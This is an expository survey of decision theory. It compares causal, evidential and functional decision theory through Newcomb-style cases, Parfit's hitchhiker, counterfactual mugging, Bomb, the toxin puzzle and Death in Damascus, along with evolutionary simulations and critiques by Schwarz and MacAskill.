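An evidentialist could reply that evidential agents lose only because they can't bind themselves in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that causal agents can't bind themselves either, so this limitation can't explain why evidential agents do worse. He allows that a bad result might not count against a theory if every theory led to it, but causal decision theory avoids this result.

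His case also avoids a flaw in an earlier attempt by Arntzenius. In Arntzenius's example, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. The agent may risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees, or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox, and a perfect predictor tells her before she bets whether she will win her bet. An evidential agent then always backs the Red Sox, since winning $2 beats winning $1 and losing $1 beats losing $2. She loses 70 cents a game on average, whereas someone who always backed the Yankees would gain 70 cents. But this comparison mixes the points of view before and after the predictor speaks. Before the announcement, evidential decision theory also recommends the Yankees. Afterwards, among people who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox do better. In the coin-toss case, by contrast, the evidential agent foresees her loss when she pays the fee.

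*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, a reply in the same journal, argues that Wells has not described any decision problem in which his main claim is true. According to the reply, his example could be any of four problems, and evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each, though they typically have better opportunities. The reply also presents a separate case in which causal agents have equal opportunities and end up poorer. If that case works, comparing agents with equal opportunities doesn't settle the dispute in favour of causal decision theory.

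Weatherson, who has his own example in which evidential agents foreseeably do worse than some causal ones, thinks the coin-toss case succeeds, but takes it to show that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments are no good. *Richness and rationality* likewise argues that the argument doesn't settle whether causal decision theory is adequate. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, still links rationality to money. His two-boxer comes to think that rational people create more wealth in the long run, though they don't necessarily have more. This suits two-boxing, since the extra $1,000 is the only money either choice can add. One-boxers will reply that they wanted the million, whether or not their choice created it.

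### When a problem is fair

Causal theorists say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor could do this. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", in which agents choose whichever act comes first alphabetically. If a predictor rewarded agents who follow this rule and punished everyone else, those agents would get rich, but their wealth would hardly show that the rule is rational.

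Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think that Newcomb's problem is fair, because its predictor responds only to what the agent will do. Suppose one predictor pays a million dollars to anyone she expects to choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Any agent can earn this by predictably choosing that option, for whatever reason. A second predictor pays only people who choose the option because it comes first in the alphabet, so someone who picks it for a better reason gets nothing. The second predictor is unfair in their sense, because she rewards a way of reasoning. Newcomb's predictor is fair like the first, since anyone who predictably takes one box can expect the million.

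They also point out that we already know alphabetical decision theory is bad, because it gives poor advice in almost every other problem. Dismissing FDT's winnings in the same way would beg the question, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. It also doesn't cover the brain-scan version if the scan detects a trait that merely tends to accompany one-boxing, because the predictor is then rewarding the trait.

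Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem is therefore unfair if a mind reader pays people for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to find an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival theory.

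But they also describe a case that their definition doesn't handle well. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but the original FDT agent always loses, while agents who follow other theories might win. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's results with those of a causal agent who faces a copy of herself, but they have no general way to construct such matching problems.

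Schwarz objects that the definition of fairness favours whichever theory is used to interpret "depends". If an outcome depends on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, evidential agents will often do better than FDT agents. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. FDT looks best only if "depends" includes dependence on the output of a decision function. Schwarz concludes that nobody has given a neutral test that FDT always passes. His objection seems right, because a one-boxer who appeals to fairness has already assumed a view of how the prediction relates to the act.

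### Procreation

Schwarz also offers a case in which following FDT makes life worse. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. The man would rather exist miserably than not exist.

A causal agent in this position has no children, since nothing he does now can prevent his own birth, and he lives more happily. An FDT agent has to ask what would be true if FDT recommended having no children. His father would then probably have had none, and the agent would probably not exist, so he has children and is miserable.

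A reader commenting on Schwarz's post defends FDT by considering the man's ancestors. If they all followed FDT and faced this choice, a policy of refusing to have children would have ended the family line long ago, and the man would not exist. The reader also argues that if father and son are certain to choose alike, a son who refuses could never have been born. Schwarz answers that he didn't mean the match to be certain, so some sons who refuse could exist.

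Whether FDT agents do better than causal agents depends partly on which causal agent we choose for the comparison. Schwarz's causal agent does well partly because his father followed FDT and had children. If his father had been a causal agent with the same choice, the son would probably never have been born. An FDT supporter could therefore call the comparison unfair, as in the case of the copied agent. But the man who is deciding already exists, and following FDT will make him miserable in return for something he can't now lose. Schwarz doubts that FDT agents do better here in any meaningful statistical sense.

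### Three ways to keep score

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring success differently. The table applies three yardsticks to Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor.

| Yardstick | Result in Newcomb's problem | Theory it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the situation the agent faces | Two-boxing pays $1,000 more, whatever the box contains | Causal |
| Average payoff over a lifetime of such situations | $990,000 a game for one-boxers, $11,000 for two-boxers | Evidential and functional |
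| Payoff to a designer who chooses the agent's disposition before the predictor examines it | The same averages | Any theory that makes the agent take one box |

Schwarz prefers something close to the first yardstick. He would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, without asking how the agent came to face them. Selfish causal agents generally do better by that test, though he admits he can't prove that the test is the right one.

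Over a lifetime, an agent's disposition also affects which situations she faces. A person known to refuse blackmail, for example, will receive fewer threats. This often favours FDT over causal decision theory, and Schwarz accepts that purely selfish people might do better with FDT in a world like ours. A lifetime comparison doesn't always favour evidential decision theory, because its followers give up $1,000 for nothing each time they face the smoking lesion.

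No decision theory does best by the designer's standard in every environment. If someone punishes agents for using FDT, a designer should build an agent that uses a different theory. A designer can also change what the agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins serve one year if they keep silent and five if they confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each twin cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own. If her twin keeps silent, the total is two years if she also keeps silent and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a causal agent with these values keeps silent. Schwarz would build an agent of this kind even though it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because he thinks such predictors almost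 never occur in a world like ours.

A causal theorist can also accept the designer's figures, because the designer acts before the prediction. To conclude from them that one-boxing is rational for the finished agent, one must also assume that the best disposition to give an agent always leads it to act rationally.

### An evolutionary contest

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) uses computer simulations to compare the theories by the payoffs that whole populations earn. In the main simulation, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each, and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1.

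The population starts with equal numbers of three types. Defectors, who represent causal agents, always defect, Cooperators always cooperate, and FDT agents calculate what to do. Before each game, each player receives a signal that identifies the other's type with 90% accuracy. With these payoffs, an FDT agent cooperates if the signal identifies her opponent as another FDT agent, and otherwise defects. After 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents, choosing high scorers more often, and removes 1%, choosing low scorers more often. It also gives a random 0.1% of the population a new type.

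Topper calculates the average first-generation score for each type:

| Type | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the first two types, because they sometimes mistake an opponent for another FDT agent. They gain more than this back when they meet each other, and over later generations they take over the population. They begin to win only when the signal is around 65% accurate. At 60% or below, they always defect and do no better than Defectors. When causal agents make up about 90% of the population at the start, FDT agents still take over eventually, but only if random changes of type keep adding to their numbers. Otherwise, the ratio stays at about nine to one.

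In a second simulation, each agent played a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents took over within 200 generations, even when the population began with only causal agents. Topper then ran six trials with random prizes and random accuracies above 50%, and FDT agents quickly took over in three of them.

In the third game, every player picks a number between 0 and 100, trying to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents settled at about 78% of the population and causal agents at 22%. This result is less informative because Topper made the causal agents ignore one another when they estimated the average. He acknowledges that this makes their reasoning rather shallow.

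The simulations show that selfish agents can prosper by recognising their own kind and cooperating with them, but not that they need FDT to do it. A simple rule such as "cooperate with anyone who carries your label" would produce the same moves in the main game. Topper leaves out evidential agents, who could also cooperate with their own type, and Schwarz's causal agents who care about others.

The prisoner's dilemma simulation also fits poorly with Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a fair problem. FDT agents respond to the signal, which shows what type of agent the other player is. They defect whenever they recognise a Cooperator, even though it would cooperate with them every time. Cooperators therefore die out because of how they make decisions, although they cooperate more reliably than the FDT agents that replace them.

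## Keeping to a policy after seeing what the predictor did

In Topper's second simulation, both boxes were transparent, so each agent could see what the predictor had done before choosing. That removes the evidential case for one-boxing, since a choice can't give an agent evidence about something she already knows. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000 behind. Its supporters think an agent should keep to the policy that was best before she saw the boxes, and many critics think this is where the theory goes wrong.

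### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city, on condition that she withdraws $1,000 there and hands it over. The driver can't enforce the bargain, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. To her, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she has arrived safely, should she pay?

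Under causal decision theory, she shouldn't pay, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, because she already knows she is in the city, so paying is evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. An agent who follows either theory can work this out in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

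The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has almost the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both boxes are full.

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|
| The driver judges whether the agent will pay once she is in the city | The predictor forecasts whether the agent will leave the $1,000 once she sees two full boxes |
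| Rescue, worth $1,000,000 | A full large box, worth $1,000,000 |
| Paying the driver $1,000 | Leaving the $1,000 |
| Death in the desert | An empty large box |

An agent who finds the large box empty can still take the $1,000, whereas the abandoned hitchhiker has no decision left to make. This is the only difference between the two cases, and it hardly affects the figures.

Causal and evidential agents who see two full boxes take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the two cases differently because of their framing. Death in the desert is vivid in one story and the abandoned money is vivid in the other, and a hitchhiker who keeps her $1,000 also betrays someone who saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions about either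 case. But the betrayal may be more than framing. If the hitchhiker values gratitude or keeping her word, any decision theory can count that as a reason to pay, and nobody owes the predictor gratitude. The hitchhiker case is therefore weaker support for FDT than it first appears.

Still, people other than FDT's inventors share the intuition behind it. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were evidential decision theorists. The one-boxers argued that committing to one box makes the million likely to be there, and after some discussion many agreed that the same reasoning supports one-boxing when the boxes are transparent.

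### FDT's calculation for transparent boxes

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if she saw the large one empty. An FDT agent who sees it full compares two outputs of her decision function for that observation:

| Output on seeing a full box | The forecast is right (99%) | The forecast is wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | The box is full and she gets $1,000,000 | The box is empty and she expects q × $1,000 |
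| Take both boxes | The box is empty and she expects q × $1,000 | The box is full and she gets $1,001,000 |

In dollars, the expected values are:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

(The 2017 paper misprints the fixed part of the second figure, $10,010, as "$110,00".) q should be 1, because the predictor forecasts only what she does on seeing a full box, so she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 beside an empty one. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. She would leave the $1,000 beside a full box whatever q was, and with q at 1, the predictor needs to be right only about 50.03% of the time for that to be the better choice.

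She pays the driver for the same reason. If the driver misjudges 1% of honest promises and 1% of dishonest ones, an agent who would pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while an agent who wouldn't pay loses an average of $990,000.

### Weighing a situation the agent can see she is not in

The bottom row is strange because the agent can see a million dollars in the box, yet when she evaluates taking both boxes, she gives 99% of the weight to the box being empty. A causal or evidential agent would give that possibility no weight.

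In the FDT formula, what the agent sees only determines which output she is choosing, here the output for "I see a full box". That output determines what she does if she really is in front of a full box, and also what an accurate predictor forecast when deciding whether to fill it. If she ruled out every possibility that conflicts with what she sees, she would account for the first effect but ignore the second.

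Some supporters go further and say that the agent can't assume that the scene in front of her is real. In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one reader argues that a predictor has to work out how the agent would respond to a full box even if she never sees one. There is an answer to how someone would react if the sky turned green, even though the sky stays blue. Likewise, an agent who would take both boxes has a definite response to a full box, though she will almost certainly never see one. Another reader finds this incoherent, because whatever is happening to an agent is real and therefore possible.

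The second reader has a point about the hitchhiker, who has no serious reason to doubt that she has reached the city. But FDT gives the same advice even to an agent who is certain of what she sees. Schwarz objects that the theory treats the fact that she can see the million as irrelevant. He adds that FDT sometimes judges an act only by scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. He calls its advice about transparent boxes "insane", though he admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

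Yudkowsky and Soares defend their answer with three arguments familiar from the opaque version. First, causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to one-box if they had advance notice, so it should also be rational to act as though one had done so. Second, an evidential agent would pay not to see inside the large box. Third, one-boxers end up richer. They think the first two arguments are persuasive because of the third, and they ask whether anyone would be sorry to learn that a beloved daughter followed FDT.

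*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, says that depends on what the parent knows. If the predictor is long dead, a parent who doesn't know what is in the boxes would hope that the daughter one-boxes, while a parent who does know would hope that she takes both. The question about the daughter thus repeats the original disagreement over whether to judge a choice from before or after someone has looked in the boxes.

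### Paying for a coin toss already lost

The hitchhiker who pays has at least been rescued. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on LessWrong, the agent who pays gets nothing in return. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

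Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying just costs $100. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory both refuse, that timeless decision theory's answer seems undefined, and that updateless decision theory (UDT) pays. Even after seeing tails, a UDT agent judges her policy by her original beliefs, which made heads and tails equally likely. FDT would also pay if it treats the coin as it treats the full box.

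Nesov's setup excludes two easy reasons to pay. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so she has had no chance to sign a contract, and she will never meet Omega again. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega made such offers regularly. Paying might then earn $10,000 in a later round, and even a causal agent could count that as a reason to pay.

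Nesov also supposed that the coin is deterministic, so that it was always going to land tails and there is virtually no branch of reality in which anyone collects $10,000. The agent must then pay for the sake of a result that could not have happened, only because she once didn't know it was impossible. He asked whether paying counts as "winning", the standard by which LessWrong's writers like to judge rationality.

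Supporters of paying sometimes answer with a symmetrical version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents who always pay gain $9,900 every time, and agents who always refuse get nothing. This shows that caring about the other branch can be profitable, but here the payers profit because Omega rewards them in the branch they are actually in. In Nesov's case, the agent who has seen tails gets nothing back, so she needs another reason to act on the value the policy had before the coin landed.

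### Bomb

MacAskill's critique contains the most powerful objection to acting on such policies. An agent must take one of two open boxes:

- Left contains a live bomb. If she takes it, she will certainly burn slowly to death.
- Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A long-dead predictor simulated the agent. If the simulated agent took Right, the predictor put a bomb in the Left box, and if it took Left, she put nothing in that box. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

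Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend Right, as would almost anyone who can see the bomb. Functional decision theory recommends Left, because if the agent's function returned "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, the Left box would almost certainly have been empty, and she would have saved $100.

MacAskill says that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent knows exactly what state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act with the best result. She doesn't need expected utility because nothing is uncertain. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything empirical by saying that a version of the principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

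FDT recommends taking Left only if the predictor's error rate is low enough. The expected loss from a policy of taking Left is the value of the agent's life multiplied by that error rate, while a policy of taking Right costs about $100. An agent who valued her life at $10 million would therefore choose Left only if the error rate were below one in 100,000. At one in a trillion trillion, the risk is far smaller than many that people accept to save $100. But this defends the policy as judged before the prediction, and the agent in the story chooses after seeing the bomb.

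The defenders deny that the later point of view is the right one. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* points out that people who would take Left virtually never find a bomb there. It quotes a reader who likens the objection to mocking the victims of a plane crash for boarding a plane that was going to crash. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this kind, compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

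These comparisons overlook that the passengers boarded before they knew about the crash and the gambler bet before the dice fell, while the agent in Bomb can still choose either box. She is like the gambler only if being a certain kind of agent already counts as having placed the bet.

Demski argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that whole procedure. The statement of Bomb includes the predictor's method and error rate, so the cases in which Left is empty are part of the problem. If MacAskill wanted an agent who simply faces a bomb and a $100 charge, he could have left the predictor out, and FDT would then recommend Right.

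Game theorists can draw Bomb as a tree that begins with the prediction. FDT picks the strategy with the best expected result over the whole tree. Causal decision theory also requires each later choice to be the best one from that point on. Demski is right that FDT's standard is well defined and that Left meets it. MacAskill can accept this and still ask why an agent at the end of one branch should care about the rest of the tree.

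He tests the idea with a choice of sandwich. Someone expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but after tasting both she prefers hummus. He says avocado was the better choice by her earlier beliefs, so it would be silly to follow a theory that relies on those beliefs. Demski replies convincingly that the best policy by her earlier beliefs was to eat whichever filling she turned out to like, which is hummus. Updateless agents use what they learn. They choose differently from ordinary agents only when their response to an observation also affects something elsewhere, such as a forecast.

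Another commenter on the critique points out that the story leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the forecast depended only on what the agent does when there is no bomb. She can then take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't, and updateless decision theory recommends the same choices as other decision theories. The disagreement remains only if the simulation also saw a bomb, but then she can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she may reason that a simulation loses nothing by choosing Right, since it will end anyway, while a real person saves her life by doing so.

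According to this commenter, UDT can't express that kind of selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world with no marker for which person in them is "me", so a UDT agent has to care about her copies as well as herself. He thinks this is a limitation for humans, who plausibly do have such selfish values, but not for an AI, because nobody has to build one with those values. A second reader replies that even a selfish person would bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agrees, but points out that she didn't bind herself, and says he doesn't know how to show that she should now act as if she had.

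### Plans that give reasons later

Philosophers had argued about this long before FDT. In the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time comes.

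You can't intend to drink the toxin if you already plan to collect the money and pour the toxin away. Kavka concluded that a rational person can't win the million, because she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink.

Kavka assumed that the billionaire can read intentions perfectly. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces this with a fallible lie detector and puts the accuracy of current methods at 70–80%. If the detector recognises truthful statements and lies 75% of the time each, someone who sincerely says she will drink the toxin expects $750,000, and someone who lies expects $250,000. Even a mediocre detector gives her a strong motive to be sincere, just as a mediocre predictor is enough to create Newcomb's problem. Wapner nevertheless finds that following his model's recommendation is irrational, so the model is useless to a rational player.

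David Gauthier thought that you should drink the toxin. He had earlier defended "constrained maximisation", a disposition to cooperate with people one expects to cooperate in return, even when cheating would bring a greater benefit at the time. Constrained maximisers gain because others can often recognise this disposition and are willing to deal with them. In the toxin case, Gauthier thought that tomorrow you should choose the act that makes your life go best among those compatible with the intention you formed tonight, which rules out pouring the toxin away.

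In later work Gauthier limited this with a test. A plan still gives you a reason if carrying it out leaves you better off than you would have been had you never adopted it. A day's illness and a million dollars is better than neither, so you should drink. The hitchhiker who planned to pay should do so, since without the plan she would be dead. But the agent who sees a bomb in Left would have lost only $100 without her plan, and the agent who has seen the coin land tails would have lost nothing. Gauthier's test thus seems to separate the cases that FDT and UDT treat alike:

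| Case, once the agent knows the outcome | Causal and evidential | Gauthier's later test, if she had planned ahead | FDT or UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in the city | Keep the $1,000 | Pay | Pay |
| Two full transparent boxes | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Toxin, with the million in the bank | Pour it away | Drink | Drink, if the billionaire in effect predicts drinking |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
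| Bomb visible in Left | Right | Right | Left, if the simulation also saw a bomb |

This middle position fits many people's intuitions, but agents who follow Gauthier's test win less on average than agents who follow UDT. An agent known to abandon her plan after tails would not receive $10,000 after heads. FDT also needs no earlier plan, so an FDT agent pays even if the driver read her character while she was asleep.

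Edward McClennen defended a related view called resolute choice. He contrasted a resolute agent with a "sophisticated" one, who chooses only among plans she expects to carry out. A sophisticated hitchhiker knows that she won't pay once rescued, so she looks for someone who can make her pay, and dies if there is nobody. A resolute hitchhiker adopts the best plan and keeps to it, although she would choose differently if she considered the later choice in isolation. McClennen's argument is largely practical, because resolute agents don't have to spend resources on contracts and other ways to commit themselves.

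### Binding oneself and choosing rationally

Schwarz accepts that the power to bind oneself would be valuable, and has some sympathy with Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's claim that ideally rational agents need it. But he denies that this power makes one-boxing a rational choice. He argues that an agent who binds herself turns her later self into something like an automaton, who carries out the plan without weighing her information and goals, and so isn't deciding. A rational agent might therefore end up taking one box, but in his view she can't rationally decide to.

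This answers the argument from precommitment, much as Burgess did by recommending that agents commit before the prediction and two-box after it. Supporters of FDT reply that an agent would not need to bind herself if she could simply act as she would have bound herself to act. Both sides can describe the same behaviour, but they disagree about what an agent should do if she never bound herself and can now see the money.

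One way to close that gap is to commit oneself to one-boxing in every Newcomb problem, including unexpected ones, as Spohn has endorsed. Schwarz objects that nobody knows whether this would make the agent richer, and gives a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque one only if she thinks the agent would two-box in the original problem. Every sensible agent takes both boxes here. Those who had committed to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

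By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, this demon is unfair because she rewards behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no important difference, since both demons favour people with a certain disposition. A reader answers that real life contains many people who trust those they judge trustworthy, and very few vengeful demons. That seems right, and it gives most of us a good reason to become trustworthy. But the argument depends on what the real world is like, so it doesn't support a rule for every possible predictor.

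MacAskill argues that causal theorists can endorse this kind of reliability by applying their theory to characters and rules as well as to acts. They can then conclude that the best kind of person pays the driver even though paying is the wrong act, which resembles the Stanford Encyclopedia's defence of a disposition to one-box. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the question of what kind of person to be with the question of how to act, so FDT isn't really competing with the theories they claim it beats. Demski answers that separating the questions doesn't settle them, because a good theory should make the best procedure and the best act agree.

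Others who find FDT's results attractive have proposed reading it as a theory of commitment. On this reading, decision theory determines which act is rational, and a separate theory covers how an agent should bind her later choices. She makes one general commitment now, to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A hitchhiker who has made this commitment pays without believing that her payment affects the past. In Bomb, an agent who has made it takes Left, as if keeping a bargain that has turned out horribly.

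The proposal makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but it doesn't reproduce all of it on causal grounds. It shares a limitation with the rule called "Son-of-CDT": a commitment made today can't affect a predictor who finished studying the agent yesterday. An FDT agent would one-box for that predictor too. The proposal's supporters reply that hardly anyone has been studied in such detail, so the gap rarely matters. They also have to say how much the agent should pretend not to know when she asks what it would have been good to commit to, since someone who had known that Nesov's coin would land tails would never have agreed to pay.

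It is also unclear whether people can make such a commitment just by resolving to. Many people keep small resolutions, such as getting up early, and they may also be able to keep a resolution to pay the $1,000 in the hitchhiker case. Few could rely on themselves to keep one that required picking up a live bomb.

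## Predictors that penalise whatever the agent chooses

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing looks $1,000 better to a causal agent whichever way she is leaning. But with some other predictors, once she settles on an act, she expects the predictor to have foreseen it, and this makes a different act look better. Critics of causal decision theory (CDT) argue that in such cases its followers pay for useless things, refuse useful ones and can lose money to anyone who predicts them a little better than chance.

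### Death in Damascus

The classic case comes from Gibbard and Harper, whose version appears in *Death in Damascus*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham used the story in a play, but it is probably much older.

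Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. He knows this, and that nothing he does now will change the entry.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent values her life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. Let p be her probability that she will stay in Damascus. Death never errs, so p is also her probability that Death will be there. Staying has a causal expected utility of (1 − p) × $1,000, and fleeing has p × $1,000 − $1.

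| Her probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $999 |
| 90% | $100 | $899 |
| 50.05% | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 10% | $900 | $99 |
| 0% | $1,000 | −$1 |

The more she expects to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. If she acted on her first calculation at 90%, she would flee, but deciding to flee would be strong evidence that Death was waiting in Aleppo. She would then want to stay, and so on.

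Under both evidential and functional decision theory (EDT and FDT), she should stay, because Death will find her in either city and staying saves the dollar.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Causal theorists usually reply that the agent shouldn't act on her first calculation. Joyce, building on Skyrms's model of deliberation, argues that the result is itself evidence. When an agent who regards herself as rational finds that fleeing looks better, she should become more confident that she will flee, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo. She should then recalculate, and repeat this until her beliefs stop changing. If she adjusts gradually, she ends up at the middle row of the table, where she gives staying a probability of 50.05% and values the two acts equally.

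Joyce says that she may then go to either city. According to Levinstein and Soares, Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells her only what to believe at this point, not which act is rational. Levinstein and Soares object that a decision theory should guide action. Joyce's answer gives some guidance, but it permits her to pay $1 to die in Aleppo.

Suppose she decides by a mental coin toss, weighted to match her final probabilities. If Death can predict the toss too, she flees just under half the time and dies every time. She is certain that she will die, yet she values each act at $499.50. A causal theorist can explain this by pointing out that, wherever she goes, she would have lived if she had gone to the other city. But the figure is a poor guide to how well either act will turn out.

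Requiring a ratifiable act, one that still looks best once she is sure of doing it, doesn't help either. Neither city is ratifiable, as the top and bottom rows show. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* asks how both options can be wrong when she has no others. Anyone who requires ratifiability must either accept that some problems have no rational choice or assume that the agent can randomise in a way Death can't foresee.

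### The Psychopath Button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described a case in which people have clearer intuitions. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Suppose pressing is worth 10 to her if she is not a psychopath and −90 if she is, and refraining is worth 0. Pressing then has the higher causal expected utility whenever she thinks the probability that she is a psychopath is below 10%. Suppose also that 91% of people who would press are psychopaths, but only 1% of those who would refrain are.

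An agent who expects to refrain puts her chance of being a psychopath at 1%. With that probability, the expected value of pressing is 10 − 100 × 0.01 = 9, so under CDT it seems she should press. But she knows that 91% of people who press are psychopaths. Her expected value conditional on pressing is therefore 10 − 100 × 0.91 = −81, so under EDT she should refrain.

Deliberation improves the causal answer. The more she leans towards pressing, the more likely she thinks it is that she is a psychopath. With these figures she reaches equilibrium when she is 10% likely to press, because her probability of being a psychopath is then 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10%. Levinstein and Soares think this is close to the right answer. But on Joyce's view she may still press, even though pressing will probably kill her.

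Some defenders of CDT treat the end of deliberation as a "mixed" decision, a weighting of the available acts, rather than a choice of one. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that this proposal, due to Arntzenius and David Wallace, relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility in many of these cases. He tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

Others deny that Egan's case is a special threat to CDT. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that the objection fails if an agent's options are intentions, a view he finds plausible. The question of what counts as an option also arose with the smoking lesion, where Ahmed held that the agent's real option is to try to smoke. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) acknowledges that the recommended act almost certainly kills the agent and seems absurd, but still defends the theory.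 Ahmed (2010), though a critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either.

### A coin that Death cannot foresee

Ahmed's own challenge, "Dicing with Death", gives the agent a chance to escape. In Levinstein and Soares's version, travel to Aleppo is free, and a man in Damascus offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1, which she can use to decide where to go. Death foresees whether she will buy the coin and, if she doesn't, where she will go, but he can't foresee how the coin will land. She will certainly die unless she uses the coin, which gives her a 50% chance of survival.

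CDT nevertheless advises her not to buy it. Let d be her probability that Death is in Damascus.

- Staying: (1 − d) × $1,000
- Going to Aleppo: d × $1,000
- Buying the coin: 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499

The first two values add up to $1,000, so at least one is $500 or more, and the coin always looks at least $1 worse than the better city. Under EDT and FDT, buying the coin is worth $499 and choosing a city herself is worth $0, so both theories recommend buying it.

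Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death* that this again ignores deliberation. A causal agent will end up undecided between the cities, and something other than further reasoning has to break the tie. The result then depends on what Death can predict. Schwarz values survival at 10 and death at 0. If f stands for the coin's fee, the averages are:

| What Death can predict | Causal agent's average | Evidential agent's average |
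|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − f |
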